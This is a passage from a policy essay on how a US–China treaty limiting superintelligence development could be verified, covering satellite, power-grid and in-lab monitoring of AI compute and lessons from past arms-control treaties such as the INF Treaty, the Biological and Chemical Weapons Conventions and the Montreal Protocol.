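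Satellite monitoring is probably the most mature method, because it needs nobody's permission and is already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that it stops working for sites below about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. In one test, an automated classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Smaller sites are hard to identify because they can use the same kind of cooling equipment as hospitals and supermarkets.

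This limit comes from a single study that used public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the limit also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state would struggle to hide 100,000 H100s, but they can't rule it out.

Electricity use can reveal much smaller groups of chips, if inspectors can trust the meters. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, asks how the US could find a secret training run split across many small sites. Even 16 H100s with their cooling would use about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. Few businesses use power so steadily. In a sample of 796 larger buildings, only six did.

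Utilities have found hidden loads of about this size. Parshall estimates that illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia once ran around 4,000 sites on stolen electricity. The power company compared the electricity it sent out with what its meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

Chips inside a larger business wouldn't stand out in this way, so inspectors would have to visit. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites could hide a group of 16 chips, and that about 130 such groups could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in two years. Inspectors who visited fewer than 3,000 randomly chosen sites a year would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one group within those two years. By the same arithmetic, they would have an even chance of finding one within six months.

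Smaller runs are much harder to catch because there are fewer groups to find. At 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would need about 24,000 visits a year. At 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft, a run would need only two groups, and the same method gives about 91,000 visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities worldwide, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year (Alva Myrdal Centre, 2026). Inspectors could therefore enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP with fairly few random visits, but could enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP only if they had tips about where to look.

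Parshall's basic figures also assume that every visit finds any chips that are there, and that power companies report their data honestly. That is reasonable if a private group is cheating. If the Chinese government were hiding the chips, it would also control the meters and could generate its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough for about 100,000 H100s.

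### Monitoring known data centres

Most chips would be in data centres that both governments knew about. The problem would be checking what those chips were doing, since a treaty might allow a company to run an existing model for its customers but not to train a new one.

Training an AI model produces a rhythm in a data centre's power use. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a test that looks for this rhythm in five minutes of data at a time. The test still detected training under most of the disguises they tried, and the other disguises slowed the training or made it less efficient. Even the runs that were hardest to detect set off the test several times as often as innocent use did, so it would catch them eventually. The test can show that training is happening, but not what the new model will be able to do.

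Security processors like those in Aarne and Petrie's model, or sealed devices beside the chips, could also report how the chips are used. Inspectors could then rerun part of a declared job to check the record. This would reveal less than letting a rival's inspectors read the code, and it could expose a violation before training ended. But it would miss hidden chips and chips without this hardware, and a state that possesses a chip can try to tamper with it.

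The technology for detecting cheating is not ready. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), which summarises a proposal for a US–China agreement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that suitable monitoring equipment would take one to two years to prepare. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), written by Chinese and Western researchers and published by the Safe AI Forum, is more cautious. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, but says that the methods vary in maturity and that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will require more research and testing.

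### Inspections, interviews and whistleblowers

Other methods need little new technology. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check whether people are doing forbidden AI research. Inspectors could interview researchers, or work permanently inside AI companies, as American regulators have done at nuclear power plants since 1978. They could also visit suspected sites at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to demand such visits, but governments have been too cautious to ever use it, so it has not detected any cheating.

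Inspections work best when inspectors know where to go. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests checking data centres for hidden rooms during construction. It acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to find a site that was underwater or otherwise hidden and whose operators kept it well secret.

Whistleblowers could direct inspectors to such a site. Scher suggests following the example of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid them over $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could also offer asylum to an informant's family.

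The chance that an insider reports a secret project depends on how many people know about it and how much they fear the government. Suppose each person who knows has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it within a year is 87 percent, but if 20 know, it is 18 percent. If fear of the government cuts each person's chance to 0.1 percent, the figure for 200 people also falls to 18 percent.

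Whistleblowing would therefore probably expose American cheating faster than Chinese cheating. It will also become less reliable as AI systems take over more of the research, because a secret project will need fewer people.

### How large a hidden project could be

The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators with both governments' cooperation could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculates that a state using the other 1.5 percent for a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. On those figures, the project could be stopped in time even if inspectors took five years to find it and sanctions took another three to work.

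The estimate is very uncertain, though. *Additional research for Plan A* says that many team members had different intuitions about secret projects and that the team still has "substantial uncertainty". Koopmanschap and Barten also leave about a million chips unaccounted for, a share of the total more than three times as large as in the estimate. Some of that difference is expected, since they rely on public information, and those chips probably belong to many owners rather than to one secret programme.

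How long inspectors have depends heavily on how much computing power is hidden. The table shows how long different numbers of H100s would take to reach 10^27 FLOP. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review would ban training above that level. The table uses Parshall's assumptions about the chips' speed and power use.

| Hidden H100s | Power, with cooling | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP | Visibility from space |
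|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 megawatts | 40 years | Looks like an ordinary building |
| 10,000 | 16 megawatts | 4 years | Usually visible unless someone conceals it |
| 100,000 | 160 megawatts | 5 months | Difficult to conceal, but perhaps possible |

Other states would have years to find and respond to a project with 10,000 hidden chips, but only five months if it had 100,000. A treaty could therefore still work if inspectors missed many small sites, provided they found the largest ones quickly.

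Nobody knows how much computation ASI needs, so these times are not estimates of how long it would take to build. A defector would also have to run experiments and turn the finished system into military or economic power, which would give inspectors more time. But a project that began with a copy of the best existing model would start further ahead.

Combining several detection methods should help. If three methods each had a 50 percent chance of finding a project, and their failures were unrelated, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 87.5 percent. In practice the failures would be related, since a government that hid a site from satellites would probably also falsify the electricity records and choose loyal staff.

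### Why reassurance exposes secrets

Some detection methods might work but be unacceptable to the states concerned. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that monitoring is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though arms races are expensive for everyone. A state has to reveal enough to convince its rival that it is complying, but that information may also help the rival attack it. An agreement is possible only if some level of openness would reassure the rival without making the state too vulnerable.

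Suppose the US would need to see 40 percent of the records from China's data centres to be confident that China was complying, and that China could safely reveal 50 percent. They could agree on anything from 40 to 50 percent. If China could safely reveal only 30 percent, they couldn't agree on any figure, even if both wanted the treaty.

Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, argue that the problem is worse when outsiders can't easily tell a technology's permitted uses from its forbidden ones, and when the technology is deeply integrated into ordinary industry. A missile silo is easy to recognise and stays where it is. A fermenter might make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector checking it could learn a company's trade secrets.

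Daley, who draws on both studies, places AI data centres somewhere in between. They are large and use a lot of power, but the same chips may serve customers, scientists and spies. An inspector checking that a training run stayed below a limit might also learn which sites do national security work and how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power.

Daley's historical example is the negotiation over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of some tremors, where they could also have spied. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the US wanted seven. The two governments disagreed about other things too. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

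Each government based its number on a political judgement about how much doubt to accept, not on seismology. If one of 100 suspicious tremors in a year had been a test (invented figures), inspectors who chose sites at random would have had a 3 percent chance of finding it with three visits and a 7 percent chance with seven.

Daley describes how opponents of the test ban stressed the assumptions most favourable to a cheat. A treaty on AI would cause similar arguments. In Parshall's figures, raising the required chance of detection from 95 to 99 percent takes only about 1.4 times as many visits, but assuming that a dangerous run needs 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26 takes about nine times as many. An American senator who opposed the treaty could therefore insist on 10^25, and nobody could prove the senator wrong.

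Daley argues that better technology can worsen the conflict between verifying compliance and protecting secrets. An AI system that could find a forbidden training run in power records could also combine those records with satellite images and hiring data to work out when a lab would finish its next model. The inspected state also has to worry about what its rival's future systems could learn from stored data. It therefore shares less information, its rival becomes less certain, and politicians there demand more access.

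This could happen, but isn't inevitable. In the earlier example, better analysis might cut the share of records the US needed from 40 percent to 20. The two countries could then still agree if the share China could safely reveal fell from 50 percent to 30, but not if it fell to 15. Daley gives good reasons to expect both figures to fall, but no evidence about which would fall faster.

Daley proposes monitoring that would reveal only whether a state is complying, and would let the inspected state check what its rival has collected. Daley admits that nobody has shown this would work against a hostile government. The two countries could test such systems together before negotiating a treaty. Scientists did this for the later test-ban treaty, but it took them two decades.

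### Inspectors inside the laboratories

Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja, of the Center for AI Safety, think governments don't have to wait for any of this. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), they propose that the US and China put human inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. They call this whole-lab inspection. The inspectors could enter offices and data centres, question staff, and read the company's messages, code and records of computer use, but they couldn't change anything.

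The companies already collect most of this information. Inspectors could use AI systems to search it for possible violations, and could check which jobs were using the most computing power. Choussat and Khoja expect that this would make a forbidden training run extremely difficult to hide in a known lab. They seem to be right, and inspectors might detect such a run within days. Inspectors could also enforce detailed rules that couldn't be checked by satellite, such as limits on how long AI systems may work without supervision.

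Choussat and Khoja also address the worry that official access would expose secrets. They think it would reveal little that a determined state couldn't steal, because employees already move between companies, publish their research and share discoveries widely within their company, and governments can bribe insiders or hack into the labs.

But stealing secrets is much harder than being given full access to them. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes state hacking organisations with 1,000 or more staff, whose operations against an AI project might last for years. This supports the claim that secrets leak, but also suggests that leaks can be slow and incomplete. The leading country would lose more from full access than its rival would. If the treaty collapsed, the two would probably resume the race closer together than before.

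Daley's concern about commercial secrets also applies to chips that do military or intelligence work, which neither government would let the other inspect. The governments could move this work to separate sites that inspectors never entered, but those would be the obvious places to cheat.

Choussat and Khoja compare their plan with American and Russian arms inspections, in which each country's inspectors counted the nuclear warheads on the other's missiles by hand. The host country could cover the warheads to hide their design, whereas whole-lab inspection would be more like giving the inspectors the blueprints.

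Inspectors inside known labs would also not see a hidden one. To find it, Choussat and Khoja rely on chip records, satellite images and electricity use, which work well for large sites but much less well for small ones. If labs leak, as they argue, spies might learn of a secret project too. But a government that intended to cheat would probably guard its project much better than companies guard their labs today.

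The US and China could probably monitor known labs with present methods. They lack the political will in large part because each country would have to reveal secrets, so the claim that only political will is missing understates the difficulty. A serious accident could change their willingness by making both governments more afraid of AI than of each other's inspectors.

### What better algorithms do to limits on computing power

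Limits on computing power get weaker as training methods improve. If the computation needed to train a given system keeps falling by two-thirds a year, a system that takes 100,000 H100 chips today would take fewer than 10,000 in a little over two years. A project that is difficult to conceal today would then be small enough for satellites to miss.

Limits on research could slow algorithmic progress. For a treaty like MIRI's, Parshall uses another researcher's assumption that algorithmic efficiency would grow by 50 percent a year instead of tripling. At that rate, the same tenfold reduction would take nearly six years.

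It is hard to check that researchers are obeying such limits, however. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind the AI models Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3, from China, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with the computing power of fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so a secret programme would eventually need bigger and more visible tests, but by then it might have years of small discoveries to build on.

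A limit on training would miss some improvements. Daley points out that a model can gain abilities without a new training run by doing more computation when it answers a question.

As a result, breakout time gets shorter while the detection lag gets longer, since the project needs less equipment. A treaty that passed the test when states signed it might fail a few years later. The parties could keep lowering the limits, but they would have to inspect more universities and ordinary businesses. Astral Codex Ten expects that once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous system, agreements that don't depend on trust will become impossible.

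### Checking a ban, a pacing agreement and a peace treaty

A ban is the easiest of the three kinds of treaty to check. If it requires all large groups of chips to be in monitored sites, finding one anywhere else proves a violation, whatever its owner says it is for. Koopmanschap and Barten note that inspectors who couldn't tell what a data centre was doing could have it switched off as a last resort, and it is much easier to check that a machine is off than what it is computing. A ban also limits how much legal AI can improve, so a secret project has to make more of the progress on its own.

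A pacing agreement may need the most intrusive inspections of any treaty option, even though it looks the easiest for states to accept. The labs would keep their chips and staff and go on improving their models, so inspectors would have to tell permitted progress from forbidden progress. That would probably require inspecting almost everything in the lab. Breakout could also be quick, because a government could order a lab to stop holding back. As the permitted level rose, a secret project that obtained a copy of the latest legal model would start closer to ASI. However, a small breach would bring only a small gain, and inspectors already inside the lab might notice it at once.

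An invasion that broke the UGPT would be easy to see, although the victim of a cyberattack may not know who launched it. But because the UGPT lets states build ASI, the first breach might come from a state that already had a decisive advantage. The breakout time would then be zero, so even immediate detection would be too late.

Inspectors looking for forbidden AI weapons before a war, as the UGPT's companion convention seems to require, would have little to measure. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* contrasts this with the 1987 treaty that banned medium-range nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union had a banned missile and a permitted one with identical first stages, and inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the radiation from their warheads. No such measurement would show whether an AI system that plans deliveries for a hospital could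 also plan an invasion.

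## How states have kept and broken arms treaties

States have been signing arms treaties for more than a century. Some researchers have studied the results by pooling statistics on many treaties, and others by looking closely at single cases.

### Whether treaties achieve their aims

The broadest statistical study of treaties' effects appeared in 2022 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Steven Hoffman of the Global Strategy Lab, a Canadian research group, spent ten years on it with a team. He writes in an article for Democracy Without Borders that they searched 11 databases, reviewed 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects. They then pooled the results of the 82 better ones.

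*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises research which found that only treaties on trade and finance made measurable progress towards their aims. Treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises and maritime issues did not. The researchers also compared four features that drafters can choose: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, seemed to help.

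Those results are weaker evidence about arms control than they seem, so they count less against a treaty on superintelligence that relies on inspectors and goodwill. The team left out treaties between only two countries, which excludes most of the nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow. Poirier and Hoffman also say that some of the treaties without measurable effects may not have had enough rigorous study.

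The method may also favour trade treaties. To compare very different outcomes, the team converted them to Z-statistics, which usually divide an estimated effect by its margin of uncertainty. A small effect in a huge data set can then score higher than a large effect in a small one. Trade economists have data on thousands of pairs of countries, while only a few dozen states have seriously considered building nuclear weapons.

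The finding on enforcement is also hard to interpret, because the governments that accept enforcement clauses may be those that intend to comply and so have little to fear from penalties. The clauses would then be correlated with good results without causing them.

Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, reach a different conclusion about oversight. They studied five international security arrangements and judged strong inspection powers vital. The two findings may be compatible, because oversight of a human rights treaty often means a committee reading reports governments write about themselves, whereas an arms inspector can count missiles. But five cases can't establish that inspections caused the better results, and Wasil and colleagues chose cases they thought had lessons for AI.

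### Do treaties change states or select them?

The main problem with all such evidence is selection bias, since the states that join a treaty may be the ones that would have done what it requires anyway.

Comparing treaty members with non-members can make an ineffective treaty look effective, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 20 out of 100 states want a certain weapon. The 80 uninterested states all join a treaty against it, as do ten of the interested ones. The treaty changes no state's behaviour, and half of the interested states in each group start a weapons programme. That is five of the 90 members, or about 6 percent, and five of the ten non-members, or 50 percent. The treaty therefore appears to have cut the rate by almost 90 percent.

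von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, looked for this effect in a treaty about money. Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) can accept Article VIII of its founding agreement, which commits them not to restrict payments abroad for ordinary trade. The data covered up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had signed restricted payments in 26 percent of the years observed, and countries that hadn't signed did so in 76 percent.

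Much of the difference existed before countries signed. The share of future signatories with restrictions began to fall sharply about four years before signing, from 70 to 31 percent. This is expected, because the IMF usually urged countries to sign only after they had removed their restrictions. Von Stein used a statistical model to account for unmeasured differences between countries, such as a government's commitment to open markets, and concluded that the legal obligation itself had little effect.

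An earlier study by Beth Simmons found that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely, while Von Stein's estimate was 13 points. Simmons and Hopkins (2005) reply in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that most of this gap has nothing to do with selection, because Von Stein had also changed how the model handled time and which countries the estimate described. When they kept those choices fixed, allowing for selection reduced the effect in the year after a restriction only from about 16 points to 13. They then compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed, and found an effect close to the original 27.

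Their more important objection is that a treaty that screens out unwilling governments can still have an effect, because it can restrain willing ones when they are later tempted to break their word. And if a government changes its policy so that it can sign, the treaty may have helped cause that change.

Simmons and Hopkins seem right that treaties can both screen for states already inclined to comply and restrain the states that join, but the estimated size of the restraint depends heavily on the statistical model. Hoffman's team found larger effects when researchers measured from the signing of a treaty than from ratification or entry into force. The team took this as a sign that negotiating a treaty changes what governments regard as normal. Screening could also explain the pattern, if states signed once they had already decided to change.

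### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The best statistical evidence on an arms treaty comes from Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, who studied the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 2016. Of the 13 earlier studies they counted, six had found less proliferation among members, and seven had found mixed results or no significant relationship.

To deal with selection, Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT in each year, then compared similar countries inside and outside the treaty. Their main result, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, was that the chance of a country pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent outside the treaty and 1.14 percent inside it.

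CSIS, an American think tank, calls this the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that anyone can settle the question. Matching can only account for things researchers can observe, and a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide it. Nuclear programmes are also few and secret, so changing the assumed start date of one can change the result. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that a hidden difference between members and outsiders would have to be quite large to reverse their finding.

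CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* reports that no country has made nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its inspections. Only North Korea has withdrawn.

The NPT might restrain governments that inherited it from predecessors with no interest in nuclear weapons. If such a government wants the weapons, it has to cheat under inspection or expel the inspectors, which would reveal its plans. A treaty on superintelligence could work the same way. Leaders frightened by an accident might sign it, and their more confident successors might find it awkward to leave.

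### German rearmament and the naval treaty

The Treaty of Versailles, which the victors of the First World War imposed on Germany in 1919, limited its army to 100,000 men and banned the country from having tanks, submarines or an air force. Allied inspectors worked in Germany from 1920.

Germany evaded the Treaty of Versailles's arms limits by training troops and developing weapons abroad. From the mid-1920s it trained pilots at a secret school in Lipetsk, in the Soviet Union, and it later tested tanks near Kazan. A German-backed office in the Netherlands designed submarines. These programs didn't make Germany strong at the time, but they gave it trained crews and tested designs that it used when it rearmed openly.

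The *Manchester Guardian* exposed Germany's military cooperation with the Soviet Union in December 1926. The German government fell within weeks, but the Allies still withdrew their inspectors in January 1927, as they had already agreed to do. When Hitler announced an air force and conscription in March 1935, Britain responded that June by signing a treaty that allowed Germany a fleet 35 percent the size of Britain's.

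Dodge and Hochberg use this case to argue that discovering a violation is worthless without the will to act on it. They are right about Versailles, but it was an unusual treaty. Germany signed under threat of invasion and never accepted the terms, and many people in Britain came to think the terms unfair. A treaty that the US and China negotiated freely would start with more support, but it could lose that support if either country came to see the treaty as a way to keep it weak.

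The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a better example of a bargain between rivals. The US, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships and aircraft carriers, with the American, British and Japanese fleets in a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. They scrapped or cancelled dozens of large warships, and the treaty prevented an expensive race in battleships for more than a decade.

Some states cheated, but mostly in small ways. The Italian cruiser *Gorizia*, for example, entered service in 1931, officially within the 10,000-ton limit. In 1936 an explosion forced it into the British dockyard at Gibraltar, where the British found that it was well over the limit, but the discovery had few consequences.

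The treaty's larger weaknesses were in what it legally allowed. It capped the size of each cruiser but not the number of cruisers, so navies competed to build more of them until a second treaty limited those too. It also let members leave with two years' notice, so when Japan no longer wanted a fleet three-fifths the size of its rivals', it could withdraw openly instead of building a larger one in secret. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and in 1937 it laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had permitted. Japanese designers had started work on the ship before the treaty expired.

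### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and was a party when it took effect in 1975, but violated it from the start. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on its biological weapons programme, many of them at Biopreparat, an organisation that officially did civilian research. They prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons.

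The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors to check whether states comply. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The US asked for an explanation the next year, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials remained suspicious but couldn't prove a violation until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of an institute in the Soviet bioweapons program Biopreparat, defected to Britain.

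Even then, the British and American governments complained mostly in private, because they did not want to weaken the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, while the Cold War was ending. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme and ordered an end to it. The US government has since accused Russia of keeping an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

It is unclear what the Soviet Union gained from its biological weapons. It never used them in a war, and it already had enough nuclear weapons to destroy any enemy. It seems to have cheated partly because many Soviet officials assumed the US was cheating too, although President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. Without inspections, the US had no good way to correct this belief. The same fear that a rival is secretly cheating could undo a ban on ASI, even if neither side wanted to race.

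Governments later tried to add inspections to the convention. According to Wasil and colleagues, the US rejected the proposed method because it worried about exposing companies' proprietary information. American AI companies, whose secrets are worth much more, would probably raise the same objection.

### The missiles that both sides destroyed

In December 1987 the US and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including those with conventional warheads. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 of them, more than twice as many as the US.

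Each side's inspectors counted the other's missiles and watched their destruction. They also kept a continuous watch outside one of the other side's missile factories, checking what came out. But the treaty allowed inspections for only 13 years, so they ended in 2001.

In 2007 Vladimir Putin complained that the treaty no longer served Russia's interests, because other countries in the region were building the missiles Russia had given up. The following year, according to American officials, Russia began flight tests of a banned cruise missile, the 9M729.

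American intelligence later described how Russia had disguised its tests of the 9M729 missile. The INF Treaty allowed tests of sea-launched missiles from a fixed launcher on land. Russia fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, and then from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Each test looked permissible on its own, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range. A state could try to evade limits on AI training in a similar way, by splitting a forbidden run into parts that were each small enough to be legal.

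In 2013 the US raised concerns with Russia about a ground-launched cruise missile, and in 2014 it publicly accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Russia denied violating the treaty and by 2018 had deployed several battalions of the missile. The US imposed export restrictions on two of the companies involved and left the treaty in August 2019. It also wanted such missiles of its own in Asia, where China had never been bound by the treaty. Within three weeks of leaving, the US tested a missile that the treaty had banned.

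The INF Treaty held for about twenty years and then failed, first through secret cheating and then through lawful withdrawal. This fits well with Goldsmith and Posner's view that states comply while their interests align. Inspections had ended before the first reported test of the missile, so better monitoring might have exposed it sooner or discouraged Russia from building it. But the US knew about the breach for six years before it left the treaty, and Russia did not reverse it in that time.

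### Chemical weapons, declared and undeclared

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the strongest inspection system of any global ban on a class of weapons. Eight states declared stockpiles totaling about 72,000 tonnes, most of it Russian and American. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checked that the stockpiles were destroyed. Russia finished in 2017 and the US in 2023.

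The US finished destroying its chemical weapons 11 years after its extended deadline. This breached the Chemical Weapons Convention, but not in the way realists have in mind. Burning nerve agents safely is slow and expensive, and local communities objected to burning them nearby. Chayes and Chayes's explanation, that governments often lack the capacity to do what they promised, fits this delay better than any wish to keep the weapons.

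However, the OPCW confirmed only that Russia had destroyed the stockpile it declared. Less than six months later, somebody used Novichok, a nerve agent of Soviet origin, to poison a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed the Russian government, which denies responsibility. The amount used was tiny compared with the 40,000 tonnes that Russia had destroyed, and far too small for an army to fight with. A small quantity matters more with AI, because a stolen copy of a powerful model fits on a few disks, and whoever has the chips to run it can make as many copies as those chips allow.

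Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the US threatened to bomb the government's forces. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries took away and destroyed. In the spring of 2014, before the last of them had left the country, the Syrian air force began dropping chlorine on towns held by rebels. Syria had been allowed to keep chlorine because it has many civilian uses.

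OPCW investigators confirmed the chlorine attacks within about five months. The attacks were almost impossible to hide because there were victims and witnesses. After a sarin attack in 2017, the US fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase. After another chemical attack in 2018, the US, Britain and France bombed three sites. The OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Bashar al-Assad's government gained an easy way to terrify its opponents and survived until December 2024, when rebels overthrew it for other reasons.

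The Syrian case partly supports both sides. The threat of force got Syria's dictator to hand over most of his chemical arsenal in the middle of a civil war. This probably saved many lives, but he kept using the chemical weapons he had left.

### The Montreal Protocol

The treaty that people cite most often as a success, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, is an environmental treaty rather than an arms treaty. States agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. An Earth.Org article, *Lessons for COP30 3 Reasons Why Environmental Treaties Consistently Fail*, puts the reduction in these chemicals at 98 percent.

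Two features of the treaty gave states a selfish reason to join. Members had to stop trading the controlled chemicals with non-members, so a country that stayed out risked losing suppliers and customers. Poorer members got money from a shared fund to pay for the change. Every UN member eventually joined.

The trade measures were credible because members gained something by applying them. A company that had switched to the new chemicals benefited when competitors who still used CFCs lost their markets. Most sanctions, by contrast, also hurt the countries that impose them.

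The protocol also had a serious case of cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which countries should have stopped producing by 2010, had been rising since about 2012. Air-monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and campaigners found factories there that used the chemical to make insulating foam. Chinese authorities closed illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again.

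China had little reason to protect the culprits. They were small companies saving money on foam, and the national government gained almost nothing from what they did. The response might have been very different if the factories had belonged to the army.

### The cases compared

| Case | What a cheat gained | How long it stayed hidden | Who found it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German rearmament | Trained crews and tested designs | A few years for the work in the Soviet Union | Journalists | The Allies withdrew their inspectors, and Britain later accepted a larger German fleet |
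| Washington Naval Treaty | Heavier cruisers | 5 years for the *Gorizia* | A British dockyard | Nothing for the *Gorizia*; Japan left lawfully |
| Soviet biological programme | Weapons it never used in war | 4 years until the leak, 14 until proof | A defector | Private complaints, then an admission in 1992 |
| Russia's 9M729 missile | Several battalions of banned missiles | About 5 years | American intelligence | Export restrictions, then American withdrawal |
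| Syria's chemical attacks | A way to terrify opponents | About 5 months | OPCW investigators, after the attacks | Air strikes and loss of voting rights |
| INF missiles, 1988 to 2008 | No major cheating known | – | – | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles |
| Declared chemical stockpiles | No large gain known | – | – | Eight states destroyed about 72,000 tonnes, some of it late |
| Montreal Protocol | Cheaper foam for some companies | About 5 years | Atmospheric scientists | China closed illegal producers |

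In the earlier example, a secret ASI project needed 24 months and other states needed six months to respond, so they had to discover it within 18 months. Only Syria's breach was discovered that quickly, and that was because Syria used the weapons. If a secret ASI project were discovered only when a state used ASI against its enemies, it would be too late to respond.

These delays are partly due to poor monitoring. Nobody inspected Soviet biology laboratories, the INF inspections had ended, and the inspectors in Germany had no satellites and no access to the Soviet Union. Inspectors inside AI companies could detect violations much faster. But in most cases governments also took far longer than six months to respond. The US left the INF Treaty six years after raising the 9M729 missile with Russia. Governments could wait because the missile changed the balance of power only slightly. They might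 move faster against ASI, although no arms treaty has tested whether they would.

Eight cases can't show how often states cheat, because historians write more about dramatic breaches than about compliance, and successful cheating may never appear in the record.

### Is breach general or rare?

This record is evidence against the strongest realist prediction, that states break treaties as soon as it suits them. The US and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles, with each side observing the other. The US spent decades and tens of billions of dollars destroying its chemical weapons, and continued even as its relations with Russia got worse. Disputes arose under the first START treaty, which reduced long-range nuclear weapons, but Wasil and colleagues report that diplomats settled them, partly through a joint commission that met several times a year.

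Realists can reply that the states gave up little that they valued. Nuclear powers had hardly any use for poison gas, CFC producers could sell substitutes, and even after the INF Treaty both sides had thousands of long-range nuclear weapons that could hit the same targets. This reply is largely right, and Downs and colleagues raised the same worry about shallow treaties. But realists who make it replace their prediction that states will generally break treaties with the weaker claim that states keep treaties that require little of them.

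In his preprint on the UGPT, Draper claims the opposite about the biological and chemical warfare treaties, writing that "interstate treaty infractions remain rare". This is roughly true if he means attacks by one state on another. Exceptions include Iraq's use of gas against Iranian troops in the 1980s, which broke an older ban on using chemical weapons in war.

A treaty on ASI has to stop states from building it, so counting attacks between states is the wrong way to judge how well past arms treaties worked as precedents. That count omits Syria's gassing of its own citizens. It also omits the biggest known breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, in which the Soviet Union built biological weapons but attacked nobody with them.

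A low violation rate is also misleading when a few states matter far more than the rest. Draper counts 183 parties to the Biological Weapons Convention. One cheat among them is a breach rate of about half a percent, but that cheat was one of the two superpowers. If every country except China or the US kept a ban on ASI, the treaty would fail despite a compliance rate of over 99 percent.

Germany, Russia and Syria all cheated when they thought their security or survival was at stake. The Soviet programme ran for years under a treaty without inspections, and Russia tested its missile after inspections had stopped. None of these four governments faced a penalty heavy enough to make it stop quickly. A ban on ASI would need stronger inspections and penalties than these treaties had, and it would require a larger sacrifice from states.

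### Where superintelligence resembles the successes

The most encouraging comparison is with the Montreal Protocol. A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, and even fewer make the most advanced AI chips, so governments have few places to watch. Damage to the ozone layer threatened every country, and so would a superintelligence that nobody could control. Trade restrictions on AI chips could also put pressure on countries that stayed out of the treaty.

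The INF Treaty is also encouraging, because two rivals could settle it between themselves and their inspectors had large physical objects to count. A ban on superintelligence would also depend mainly on two countries, and data centres are much bigger than missiles.

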